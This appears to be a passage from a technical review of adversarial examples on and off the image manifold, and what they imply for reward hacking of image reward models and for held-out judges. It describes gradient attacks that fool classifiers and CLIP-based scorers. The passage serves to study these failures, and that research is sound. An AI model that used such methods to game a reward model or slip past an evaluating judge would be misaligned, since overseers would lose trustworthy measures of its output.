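Training produced much worse coefficients than this example. With a million training points, the quadratic network made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, yet well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range (the paper gives counts of both 325 and 394). The paper's estimates of the error rate range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹¹. With 50 million points, all the coefficients were correct and no errors remained to exploit. More data therefore removed the errors of a network whose form suited the task, but the ordinary network still made errors after training on the same amount. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network starting from a perfect solution,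 its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

High average accuracy on the data therefore gives little protection against an optimiser that searches within the data's support. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but a model with merely low error on its data can still lead to a policy far worse than the best available. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes. On the spheres, the optimiser likewise moves from typical points to extremely rare ones, although it never leaves the support. The same difficulty arises in practice with robot policies. According to *CriticHack* (2026), a reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a policy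 has learned to act on the wrong object.

### Real images are not spread over a sphere

The geometric argument may not apply to real data, which look nothing like a uniform sphere. The argument needs each class to be spread widely. In Shafahi and colleagues' version, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the highest density the class reaches anywhere, and it becomes meaningless if a class is packed tightly enough into a small region.

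In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give a counterexample on the sphere itself. One class is packed within 0.1 of a single point, with its density rising without limit towards that point, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that separates the cluster with a flat cut is then robust to small changes to most points. They also prove more generally that a robust classifier exists whenever each class is confined to its own region and the regions are far enough apart.

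Gilmer and colleagues had already found that their bound doesn't carry over to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They constructed a set containing 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away, much closer than the geometry requires. A network trained on adversarial examples had a higher error rate, 1.4 per cent, but its errors were about 5.0 away. On the spheres, the only way to move errors much farther away is to make fewer of them, but on MNIST a different training method moved them farther away. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found similarly that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distance from test images to the decision boundary depended much more on the training method than on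 test accuracy.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much of classifiers' vulnerability to small perturbations geometry could explain on CIFAR-10. They found a possible error region that contained 14 per cent of the images, and only 29 per cent were either inside it or within a standard small perturbation of it. A robustly trained classifier with a 13 per cent error rate failed on 53 per cent of images under perturbations of the same size. Geometry therefore makes at most about half of those failures unavoidable.

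The sphere argument applies better to generators. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) considers images that a smooth generator makes from Gaussian noise. If moving the noise by one unit changes the image by at most L, and no label covers more than half of the images, then more than 80 per cent of the images are within 2L of another image from the same generator with a different label. This distance is small compared with the size of an image when the noise has many dimensions and the generator is smooth. In tests on CIFAR-10, real classifiers changed their labels after moves more than ten times smaller than the bound, even when the changed image had to be one the generator could produce.

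They also prove that if any classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make, its nearest off-manifold errors are at least half as far away as its nearest on-manifold errors. The replacement doesn't fix the on-manifold errors, because it leaves the generator's own images unchanged.

### More pixels, smaller perturbations

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) test the objection most directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to several sizes each, so that the number of dimensions changed while the content stayed nearly the same.

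They first checked whether the classes are spread widely enough for the geometric guarantees to apply. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed its volume. For seed images of 96 by 96 pixels, the average class fitted in a box with a volume of roughly e^(−80,000), where the space of all possible images has volume 1. They had to add altered copies of the same images to each class, so the true classes may be larger, but the measured volumes are so far below what the guarantees require that this is unlikely to matter.

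Adversarial examples became easier to make as images grew, although they might have become rarer or harder to find if the geometric argument were the whole explanation. The study attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, at image sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

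These figures are per pixel, and the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. The total distance to an error rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, but it shrank relative to the images' vector norm, which grew about sixfold.

Adversarial examples persist where the assumptions behind the sphere bound fail, so the bound cannot explain them there. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. Their attacks could change pixels in any direction, so the results don't separate errors on the image manifold from errors off it.

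## Image classifiers attacked along and away from an estimated manifold

On the two spheres, a search can return to the manifold after each step by dividing the point by its length. Real images have no such formula, so an attack along their manifold has to estimate it first. Three studies did this between 2018 and 2022, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold and that errors on it behave like ordinary test errors. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) found that attacks off the manifold need much smaller changes than attacks along it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that attacks along the manifold succeed more often. The networks are small by current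 standards, but most of the disagreement comes from measurement choices that also arise with reward models.

### Searching a decoder's latent space

Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, which consists of three networks. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, a decoder turns z back into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output. The images that the decoder can produce serve as the estimated manifold. To attack a classifier f at an image x with label y, they look for a change ζ to the latent numbers that solves

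maximise loss( f(dec(enc(x) + ζ)), y ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3 in size.

The gradient passes back through the classifier and the decoder, so every candidate image is a decoder output. On EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, the attack removed the tail of an 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it removed a pullover's collar. An ordinary attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, added what looked like random noise. The on-manifold errors were much harder to find.

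They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, and six numbers control how far the letter is shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They measured an attacked image's distance from the manifold by searching for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. The search almost always returned the original test image, so that distance was about equal to the length of the perturbation.

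Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but so would a random perturbation. In a space of 784 pixels, 99.6 per cent of its length would lie off a six-dimensional manifold. On EMNIST, where the manifold is approximated by a flat subspace through 50 neighbouring images, the figure would be about 97 per cent. Finding adversarial examples off the manifold therefore can't show that the attack is biased towards off-manifold directions.

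Stutz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold, so the loss barely changes along it and the gradient must be nearly perpendicular to it. This argument doesn't carry over to reward models, because a useful reward model gives different scores to different real images. Its gradient should therefore have a substantial component along the manifold.

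In their most influential experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed, and against simple fully connected networks it stayed close to 100 per cent whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. But a low test error doesn't necessarily make such errors hard to find, since the search on the spheres found errors where millions of random test points had revealed none.

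Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, also affected the two kinds of error differently. Adding on-manifold examples improved test accuracy. The gain was largest on FONTS with few training images and smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs approximated the manifold less well. Training with ordinary adversarial examples took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of normal training.

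### When a move along the manifold changes the right answer

An attack can change an image of a 5 into an image of a 6 without leaving the manifold of handwritten digits. If the classifier then predicts "6", it is correct, so the attack has not exposed an error. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if the classifier's prediction differs from the original label y while y is still the most probable label for the changed image under the true data distribution.

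Nobody knows that distribution for real images, so they enforced the condition indirectly by training a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that the decoder for fives would produce only fives. When they trained a single VAE-GAN on all classes, some attacked images crossed into another class even after they cut the latent limit from 0.3 to 0.1. Adversarial training on these images slightly reduced accuracy because some labels were now wrong.

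Limiting the size of a change doesn't always preserve the label either. Tsipras and colleagues had used a simple dataset to argue that a classifier can't be both accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two numbers. The first number equals the label 90 per cent of the time, and the second comes from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 3 or −3, depending on the label. The attacker may shift the second number by 6, which can move an example labelled +1 from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3). The odds that an example with these new numbers has the label −1 are 9e¹⁸ to 1, or about 590 million to 1. The best possible answer is then −1, so Stutz and colleagues don't count the shifted example as adversarial.

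For a reward model, the true objective takes the place of the label. An optimiser that raises the score by moving along the manifold may have made the image better, which is what the developer wanted. Distance to the data can't show whether the image improved, so a claim of on-manifold exploitation needs separate evidence about quality, usually from people.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) later made human judgement part of the definition. It considers attacks with no limit on pixel changes, such as recolouring a wall. Most people must still give the changed image its original label, the classifier must get it wrong, and people must rate it as hardly more "modified" than images from the original dataset. Because the comparison is with that dataset rather than with ideal photographs, an attacked image may keep the low resolution and odd lighting of its source.

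In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks failed the last condition because people could still tell that the images had been altered. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, which researchers often treat as a good approximation of the image manifold.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues set out to explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and look like noise. They imagined the data on a horizontal sheet inside a three-dimensional box, with red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a network on such data, its decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between clusters.

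In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the short "clinging" phase, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the longer "dimpling" phase, it bends just enough to put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, so training favours a large gradient in that direction. Every example then has the boundary a short distance above or below it. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving the image perpendicular to the manifold, and there is no reason for that change to look like anything in the other class.

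There is less evidence for these phases in real networks. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. That fits the theory, but the boundary of an untrained network was already close to the images.

For the attack itself, they trained an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder without the discriminator, on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes and cars. It compresses the 3,072 numbers in an image to 128. They then approximated the manifold near each test image as follows:

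1. Encode the image.
2. Nudge one of the 128 latent numbers slightly, decode, and record how the picture changes.
3. Repeat for every latent number. The recorded changes span a flat surface, which serves as the tangent space.

At each step, the attack projected the gradient either onto the estimated manifold or off it. The off-manifold attack changed the predicted class at an average distance of 0.305, almost the same as an unrestricted attack, while the on-manifold attack needed 1.87. The off-manifold changes looked like noise around the object, while the on-manifold changes made sense to a person. For example, to change the prediction from "plane" to "bird", the on-manifold attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

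The two attacks searched different numbers of dimensions, so the sixfold difference in distance is not necessarily strong evidence that classifiers are weakest off the manifold. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image and its gradient points in a random direction, restricting the attack to k of n dimensions multiplies the distance by about √(n/k). The table compares this factor with the one Shamir and colleagues measured.

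| | Share of dimensions on the estimated manifold | Expected increase in distance for a random gradient | Measured increase for the on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

The on-manifold attack was harder than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was much easier. Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect came from its on-manifold part, and found 8, 4 and 2 per cent for the three datasets. Per dimension, on-manifold directions contributed about as much as off-manifold directions, or more. Off-manifold directions account for most of the effect mostly because there are so many of them. Their dominance is still a serious problem for an optimiser that can move freely in pixel space, but it can arise without a specially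 shaped decision boundary.

The estimate of the tangent space is also quite rough. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about four times the size of the on-manifold perturbation and 26 times the size of the off-manifold one. Shamir and colleagues computed the tangent space at the reconstruction but applied it at the original image, so the "on-manifold" attack moves parallel to the estimated manifold at a distance from it. The recognisable wings and colours suggest that the directions were still useful.

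### Attacks in the directions where images vary most

Xiao and colleagues estimated the manifold in two ways, one of which was to search a generative model's latent space, much like Stutz and colleagues. The table shows classifiers' accuracy under this attack and under an ordinary pixel attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
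| MNIST, standard training | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

The paper reports that on-manifold attacks have higher success rates, but with standard training this was true only on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. The large differences appeared after adversarial training on pixel attacks, which protected the networks against those attacks. Likewise, a CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks kept 26.7 per cent accuracy against them but only 3.2 per cent against pixel attacks. Training on both kinds gave 28.5 per cent against latent attacks and 49.8 per cent against pixel attacks, so protection against one didn't have to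 reduce protection against the other.

The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the latent values by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit based on the quality of the resulting images, which could be far from the originals in pixel space.

Their other method avoids this problem. For each class, they found the directions in which the training images vary most (the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) and those in which the images vary least. They then restricted an attack to one group or the other, with the same limit on total distance. A standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 12 per cent when the attack used the 500 directions of greatest variation, to 22 per cent with the 500 of least variation, and to about 5 per cent with all 3,072 directions.

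For an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions, the accuracies were 58.74 and 66.43 per cent. The text gives the lower figure for the directions of least variation, which contradicts its conclusion in the same paragraph, so the two labels are probably swapped.

Xiao and colleagues also prove results for data from Gaussian distributions, where the manifold is known. If the data have variance λ in some direction, adversarial training makes the fitted model behave as though the variance were larger by a factor of

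½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλ)),

where a larger L means a weaker attacker. With L = 10, a direction with variance 1 gets a factor of 1.19, and a direction with variance 0.01 gets a factor of 13.7. The model becomes tolerant of changes in directions where the data hardly vary and stays about as sensitive as before in directions where they vary a lot. That is the sense in which adversarial training attends to off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. Covariance measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

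The theorem simplifies the problem by limiting the attacker's average change instead of each individual change. It also measures damage by how improbable an attacked point is under the model, which becomes infinite once the point leaves a truly flat manifold. By this measure, off-manifold attacks are more harmful, which is the opposite of the paper's main experimental finding.

### Why the three studies seem to disagree

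The studies differ most in what they count as the manifold. FONTS has six dimensions, the autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has 128, and Xiao and colleagues allow 500 or more. A flat 500-dimensional space contains blurred pictures and double exposures as well as real planes and cars. An attack inside it makes smooth, large-scale changes, but a stricter definition would count many of the results as off-manifold.

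The studies also differ in how many directions each attack can use. Shamir and colleagues compare 128 on-manifold directions with the remaining 2,944 and find off-manifold attacks much more effective. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison of the 500 directions of greatest variation with 500 others, attacks along the former are modestly more effective. Both results can hold for the same classifier if each manifold direction is slightly more effective than each off-manifold one but there are far fewer of them.

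The studies also differ in how they guard against changing the true label. Stutz and colleagues restrict each search to one class, and Xiao and colleagues give the label to their generative models, which usually helps but can fail for large latent changes. The tangent-space attack has no such safeguard, so a plane given a bird's colours and shorter wings may no longer be a clear picture of a plane. If so, some of the on-manifold "errors" at distance 1.87 are reasonable answers, and real errors are rarer or farther away than that figure suggests.

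None of this undermines the finding that the same networks make both kinds of error and that fixing one can leave the other unchanged.

### Which errors carry over to other models

Shamir and colleagues left open why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, even one with a different architecture or training data. If a perturbation only exploits a network's arbitrary behaviour off the manifold, there is no obvious reason for it to fool a second network.

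Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images of things such as cats, used it to produce adversarial examples, and labelled each one with the wrong class the network had assigned it. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images classified many normal test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain features that do predict the class, although people don't notice them. Shamir and colleagues argue that the new network's boundary stays close to the shifted images and ends up nearly where the old one was. On either account, off-manifold perturbations carry some information useful to more than one network.

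More recent results suggest that much of the effect of off-manifold perturbations is specific to one model. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures using the gradients of one network, ResNet-50, and tested the results on 12 others. A plain attack fooled the other networks 15.24 per cent of the time on average. Suppressing components that they regard as off-manifold raised the rate to 20.21 per cent, with the same limit on the size of the change. They suggest that different models' boundaries agree near real images and diverge away from them.

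The paper's explanation goes further than its measurements, because it doesn't directly measure how far the perturbations are from the image manifold. By default, it suppresses off-manifold components by shrinking the picture slightly and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. Fine noise is a large part of what lies off the manifold, but the two are not the same.

Evidence from unaltered images supports the same conclusion. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) discusses natural photographs that many classifiers get wrong, and suggests that the classifiers have learned the same misleading cues. For example, a classifier that relies on the ocean to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand. Separately collected datasets contain the same association between sharks and water, so training on different data doesn't remove the error.

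Collins and colleagues also tried to generate such images with a diffusion model. When they guided the sampler with an ordinary classifier's gradient, the images differed from the unguided ones by little more than a tiny adversarial perturbation, so passing a gradient through a generator didn't guarantee a meaningful on-manifold change. When they steered the sampler towards images that combined features of the true and target classes, the errors transferred much better. However, the correct label is least clear for these images, so some of the transfer may come from classifiers agreeing on a defensible answer.

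An older result fits less well with these findings. Stutz and colleagues tested their attacks on networks other than the one that supplied the gradients, and success on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell from 80 per cent or more to 10 per cent or less in some cases. The fall was sharp for both on-manifold and ordinary attacks. This may be because clean pictures of single characters have no backgrounds to mislead every network in the same way. On-manifold errors seem to transfer when models share a misleading cue, and lying on the manifold doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

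Attacks also tend to transfer better between similar models. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier findings of similar perturbations across related architectures. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations made for one ResNet on CIFAR-10 transferred much better to other ResNets than to vision transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that identify changes between satellite images. Attacks succeeded 88.11 per cent of the time on the model they were made for and 4.43 per cent of the time, on average, on others. The highest transfer rate, 26.59 per cent, was between two models that shared an image encoder.

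### What a held-out judge can detect

Developers often look for reward hacking with a held-out judge, a scorer that took no part in the optimisation. The transfer results suggest which exploits it will catch. Write the two scores as

reward model: r = q + s + a
held-out judge: j = q + s + b

where q is the true quality, s is the error the two models share, and a and b are errors specific to each. Training raises r by any means available, including a and s, but has no particular reason to raise b. The gap r − j equals a − b, so it grows when the generator exploits the reward model's own errors. The shared error cancels out. If the generator exploits s, both scores rise together, and they can do so while q falls.

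If off-manifold errors are mostly specific to one model, a held-out judge should be good at detecting them. It should be much worse at detecting plausible images that exploit a misleading cue both models rely on.

The judge's independence matters more than its accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiment by Liu, Guo and Gao, the plain attack on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet, another convolutional network, 37.5 per cent of the time, but fooled the transformer ConViT-B only 5.6 per cent of the time. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so one may not be a reliable check on the other. ImageReward is built on BLIP and is probably more independent, though its raters may have overlooked the same faults as the raters for the other two.

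These inferences rest on classifiers and mostly on tiny perturbations. A generator trained against a reward model for thousands of steps can make much larger changes, so the transfer rates may not stay the same. A very different kind of judge may help, but it can also miss some attacks. When Fazlija and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, to screen for altered pictures, it consistently flagged the results of four of their six attacks, whereas the human participants noticed all six.

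## Gradient ascent on pixels from random noise

The attacks on image classifiers start from a real picture and change it by a limited amount. A search can also start from random pixels, with no generator and no limit on how much the pixels change. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called the results "fooling images". People can't recognise anything in them, but a classifier assigns them to a class with near certainty.

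They tried two kinds of search. Gradient ascent started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and changed the pixels until AlexNet, then a well-known classifier, gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99 per cent. The other method was evolution, which mutates images at random and keeps those that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. When each pixel mutated separately, the images looked like static. They fooled a digit classifier with 99.99 per cent confidence within 50 generations, but on ImageNet the median confidence was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. The ImageNet median was low because the search was too short. When Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment in *SPOOF* with about six times as many queries per class, the median reached 99.91 per cent for AlexNet and 99.49 per cent for ViT-B/16, a newer classifier based on a transformer.

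Training on fooling images helped only sometimes. When Nguyen and colleagues added them to the digit data as an extra class and retrained, the evolutionary search still found new ones after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence for images with regular patterns from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Their explanation was that a classifier has to divide up the whole space of images, so the area it gives to a class may be much larger than the area the training examples occupy. Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure that area.

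### Sampling the perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ such that p(c | x) > p₀ }.

Here D is the number of values in an image, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to the class, and p₀ is usually 0.9. They collect members of this set by projected gradient ascent:

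1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the pixels, and take a step along it.
3. Replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
4. Stop if p(c | x) is now above p₀. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The projection in step 3 only keeps the pixel values valid. Nothing in the procedure pulls the image towards natural images.

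They then estimate the dimension of the set from up to a million samples, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Directions with little variance add almost nothing to the ratio.

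The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is more local. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of samples whose ratio exceeds m is m⁻ᵈ, so a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes gives d. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and about 1.001 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the large values below are lower bounds.

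| | Values per image | Participation ratio, ascent samples | Two-neighbour estimate, ascent samples | Same estimates for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | about 10 and 22 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |
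| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated | about 20 (first estimate only) |

The captions tested on full-size CLIP images included "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimensions for the control were statistically indistinguishable from those for real captions, and all the samples looked like noise. The size of the region therefore seems to depend little on the caption's meaning.

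The network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The region therefore has all D dimensions for every such network, and the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread within it. The set of images that people would recognise as a cat also has all D dimensions, because faint static doesn't make a cat unrecognisable. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's region with natural photographs. This exaggerates the gap between people and networks, because natural photographs are a much smaller set than the images people would recognise as cats. The gap is still real, because nobody would accept the noise samples as cats.

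A high-dimensional region also doesn't have to fill most of the space. Class probabilities add up to 1, so an image can't be above 0.9 for two classes at once. The ten CIFAR-10 regions therefore can't overlap and have to share the space. As in Gilmer and colleagues' work on spheres, a set can be a small part of a high-dimensional space and still lie close to almost every point in it.

### CLIP scores that photographs don't reach

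CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues define its region as the images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's vector. White noise starts at 0.25, and a good photograph scores about 0.3. An optimiser would therefore gain about 0.05 by turning the noise into a good photograph, but 0.35, about seven times as much, by turning it into different noise that scores 0.6.

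A single image can outscore the real matches for several captions at once. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) started from a random image and took 1,000 gradient steps, each to increase its similarity to whichever of ten famous artworks' titles it matched least. The resulting image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, while the artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

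Freiberger and colleagues connect this to CLIP's "modality gap". CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate parts of its vector space, so even a perfectly matching photograph stays some distance from its caption. They suggest that this limit applies to images on the natural manifold, and that an image off the manifold can get closer to the text. Their fooling images became less effective when they reduced the gap, which supports this explanation.

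This matters for reward models because many of them start from CLIP. Training methods still use the older ones. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, includes CLIP similarity, PickScore and a later version of HPSv2 among its rewards. When CLIP similarity is the reward, the result applies directly, and the gradient keeps pointing towards higher scores than photographs reach.

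The risk is nearly as direct for the aesthetic predictor, because it gives the same rating to any two images with the same CLIP vector. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) started from a grey image and adjusted it to match the CLIP vector of a real picture. With ordinary CLIP, this produced adversarial noise. If the match is close, the predictor should rate this noise about as highly as the picture.

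Salvatore and colleagues measured only CLIP. The corresponding regions could be smaller for PickScore and HPSv2, because further training on comparisons of recognisable pictures changed the CLIP weights they started from.

### How far away is the region?

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues work out a simple case. The high-scoring region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre, inside a D-dimensional cube of images. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

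(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term covers directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each such direction contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance in the ellipsoid's own directions, and it vanishes if the radii are large enough. For comparison, two random images have an average squared distance of 512. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the sum of the two terms fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

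Dimension alone isn't sufficient. As R shrinks to zero, the formula approaches 512 whatever d is, because a tiny ellipsoid is about as far away as a point. The paper chose the radii so that the ellipsoid's volume roughly matched an estimate for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, so the example describes a region of plausible size.

The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ in robust accuracy, the share of test images they still get right under a standard set of attacks. If the explanation is correct, the more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that are farther from random images. Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from a random starting image to the sample found by ascent rose from near zero to about 600. (The search may miss the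 nearest member of the region, so these distances are upper bounds.)

The appearance of the samples also changed. One network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, for classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another network, with 43 per cent robust accuracy, had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 and produced no recognisable samples. Croce and colleagues found a similar difference in CLIP. After they trained it to resist small adversarial changes, adjusting a grey image to match a picture's vector gave a recognisable version of the picture.

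These are correlations across networks trained in many different ways, so they can't show that lowering the dimension would itself make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios about 25 times those of natural images.

### Does the starting noise determine the dimension?

Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the ascent barely moves the sample, the participation ratio mostly measures the noise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for how sample size affects this measure. By that formula, a million images of pure noise with 3,072 values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the standard network. For images with 150,528 values, the formula gives about 131,000,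 in the same range as their figures for CLIP and ResNet-50.

For the standard classifier, the participation ratio adds little to the distance measurement, because the ascent reaches the region after a very short move and the samples keep the spread of their starting points. The two-neighbour estimate has the same weakness, since Chun and colleagues describe it as often highly sensitive to noise.

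The comparison between networks partly answers this objection. All 18 searches started from the same kind of noise, yet the participation ratio fell more than tenfold for the robust networks, so the starting point doesn't determine the result. The small CLIP images had a ratio of 2,650, clearly below the value for pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from natural images and found slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with those from noise, but they don't report dimensions for that test.

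Better evidence comes from an earlier method that doesn't measure the spread of samples. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started with a training picture from a class other than the target and used gradient ascent to move it along only a few random directions. A flat slice usually meets a flat region if their dimensions add up to at least D, and a similar rule holds for more general shapes. For every CIFAR-10 class, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach a probability of 50 per cent, which puts the region's effective dimension above 3,000. Drawing the starting points from other distributions made no difference.

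In the same work, however, networks with higher-dimensional high-scoring regions were more robust to random noise and other common image corruptions, the opposite of what Salvatore and colleagues found for deliberate attacks. So a large high-scoring region isn't always a sign of a fragile network.

### A threshold that excludes photographs

The other objection concerns CLIP's threshold of 0.6. Matching photographs score below it, so it is unsurprising that the region's members don't look like photographs. Salvatore and colleagues chose the high threshold because plain noise scores almost as high as photographs, so a threshold near 0.3 would hardly separate the concept from the background.

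The objection has less force for the size of the region than for its contents. Any image that scores above 0.6 also scores above 0.3, so lowering the threshold would add the photographs but keep all the noise. It also doesn't apply to the standard classifier, which often gives correctly classified test images more than 95 per cent confidence. A threshold of 0.9 lets many of these in, and ascent from noise still ended in noise. (For the robust networks it does apply, since they typically give such images only 60 to 70 per cent.)

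In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image rather than noise. They tried 50,000 random changes to single colour values and kept those that raised CLIP's similarity to a caption. The final images differed from blank white in only about 0.3 per cent of their values but scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. When they added 1,000 of these images, one per class, to 1.28 million photographs, the matching near-white image ranked first in 32.1 per cent of searches.

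Starting from dense random noise nearly removed the effect. This result doesn't contradict Salvatore and colleagues, because changing one value at a time is a much weaker search than following a gradient, which can change every pixel at once. The nearly blank images transferred poorly to other networks, and compression or cropping reduced their scores.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these images occupy isolated pockets, because the score often dropped when they blended one with a real photograph. But a drop along a straight line between two images doesn't show that a pocket is isolated, since a curved path between them might keep the score high.

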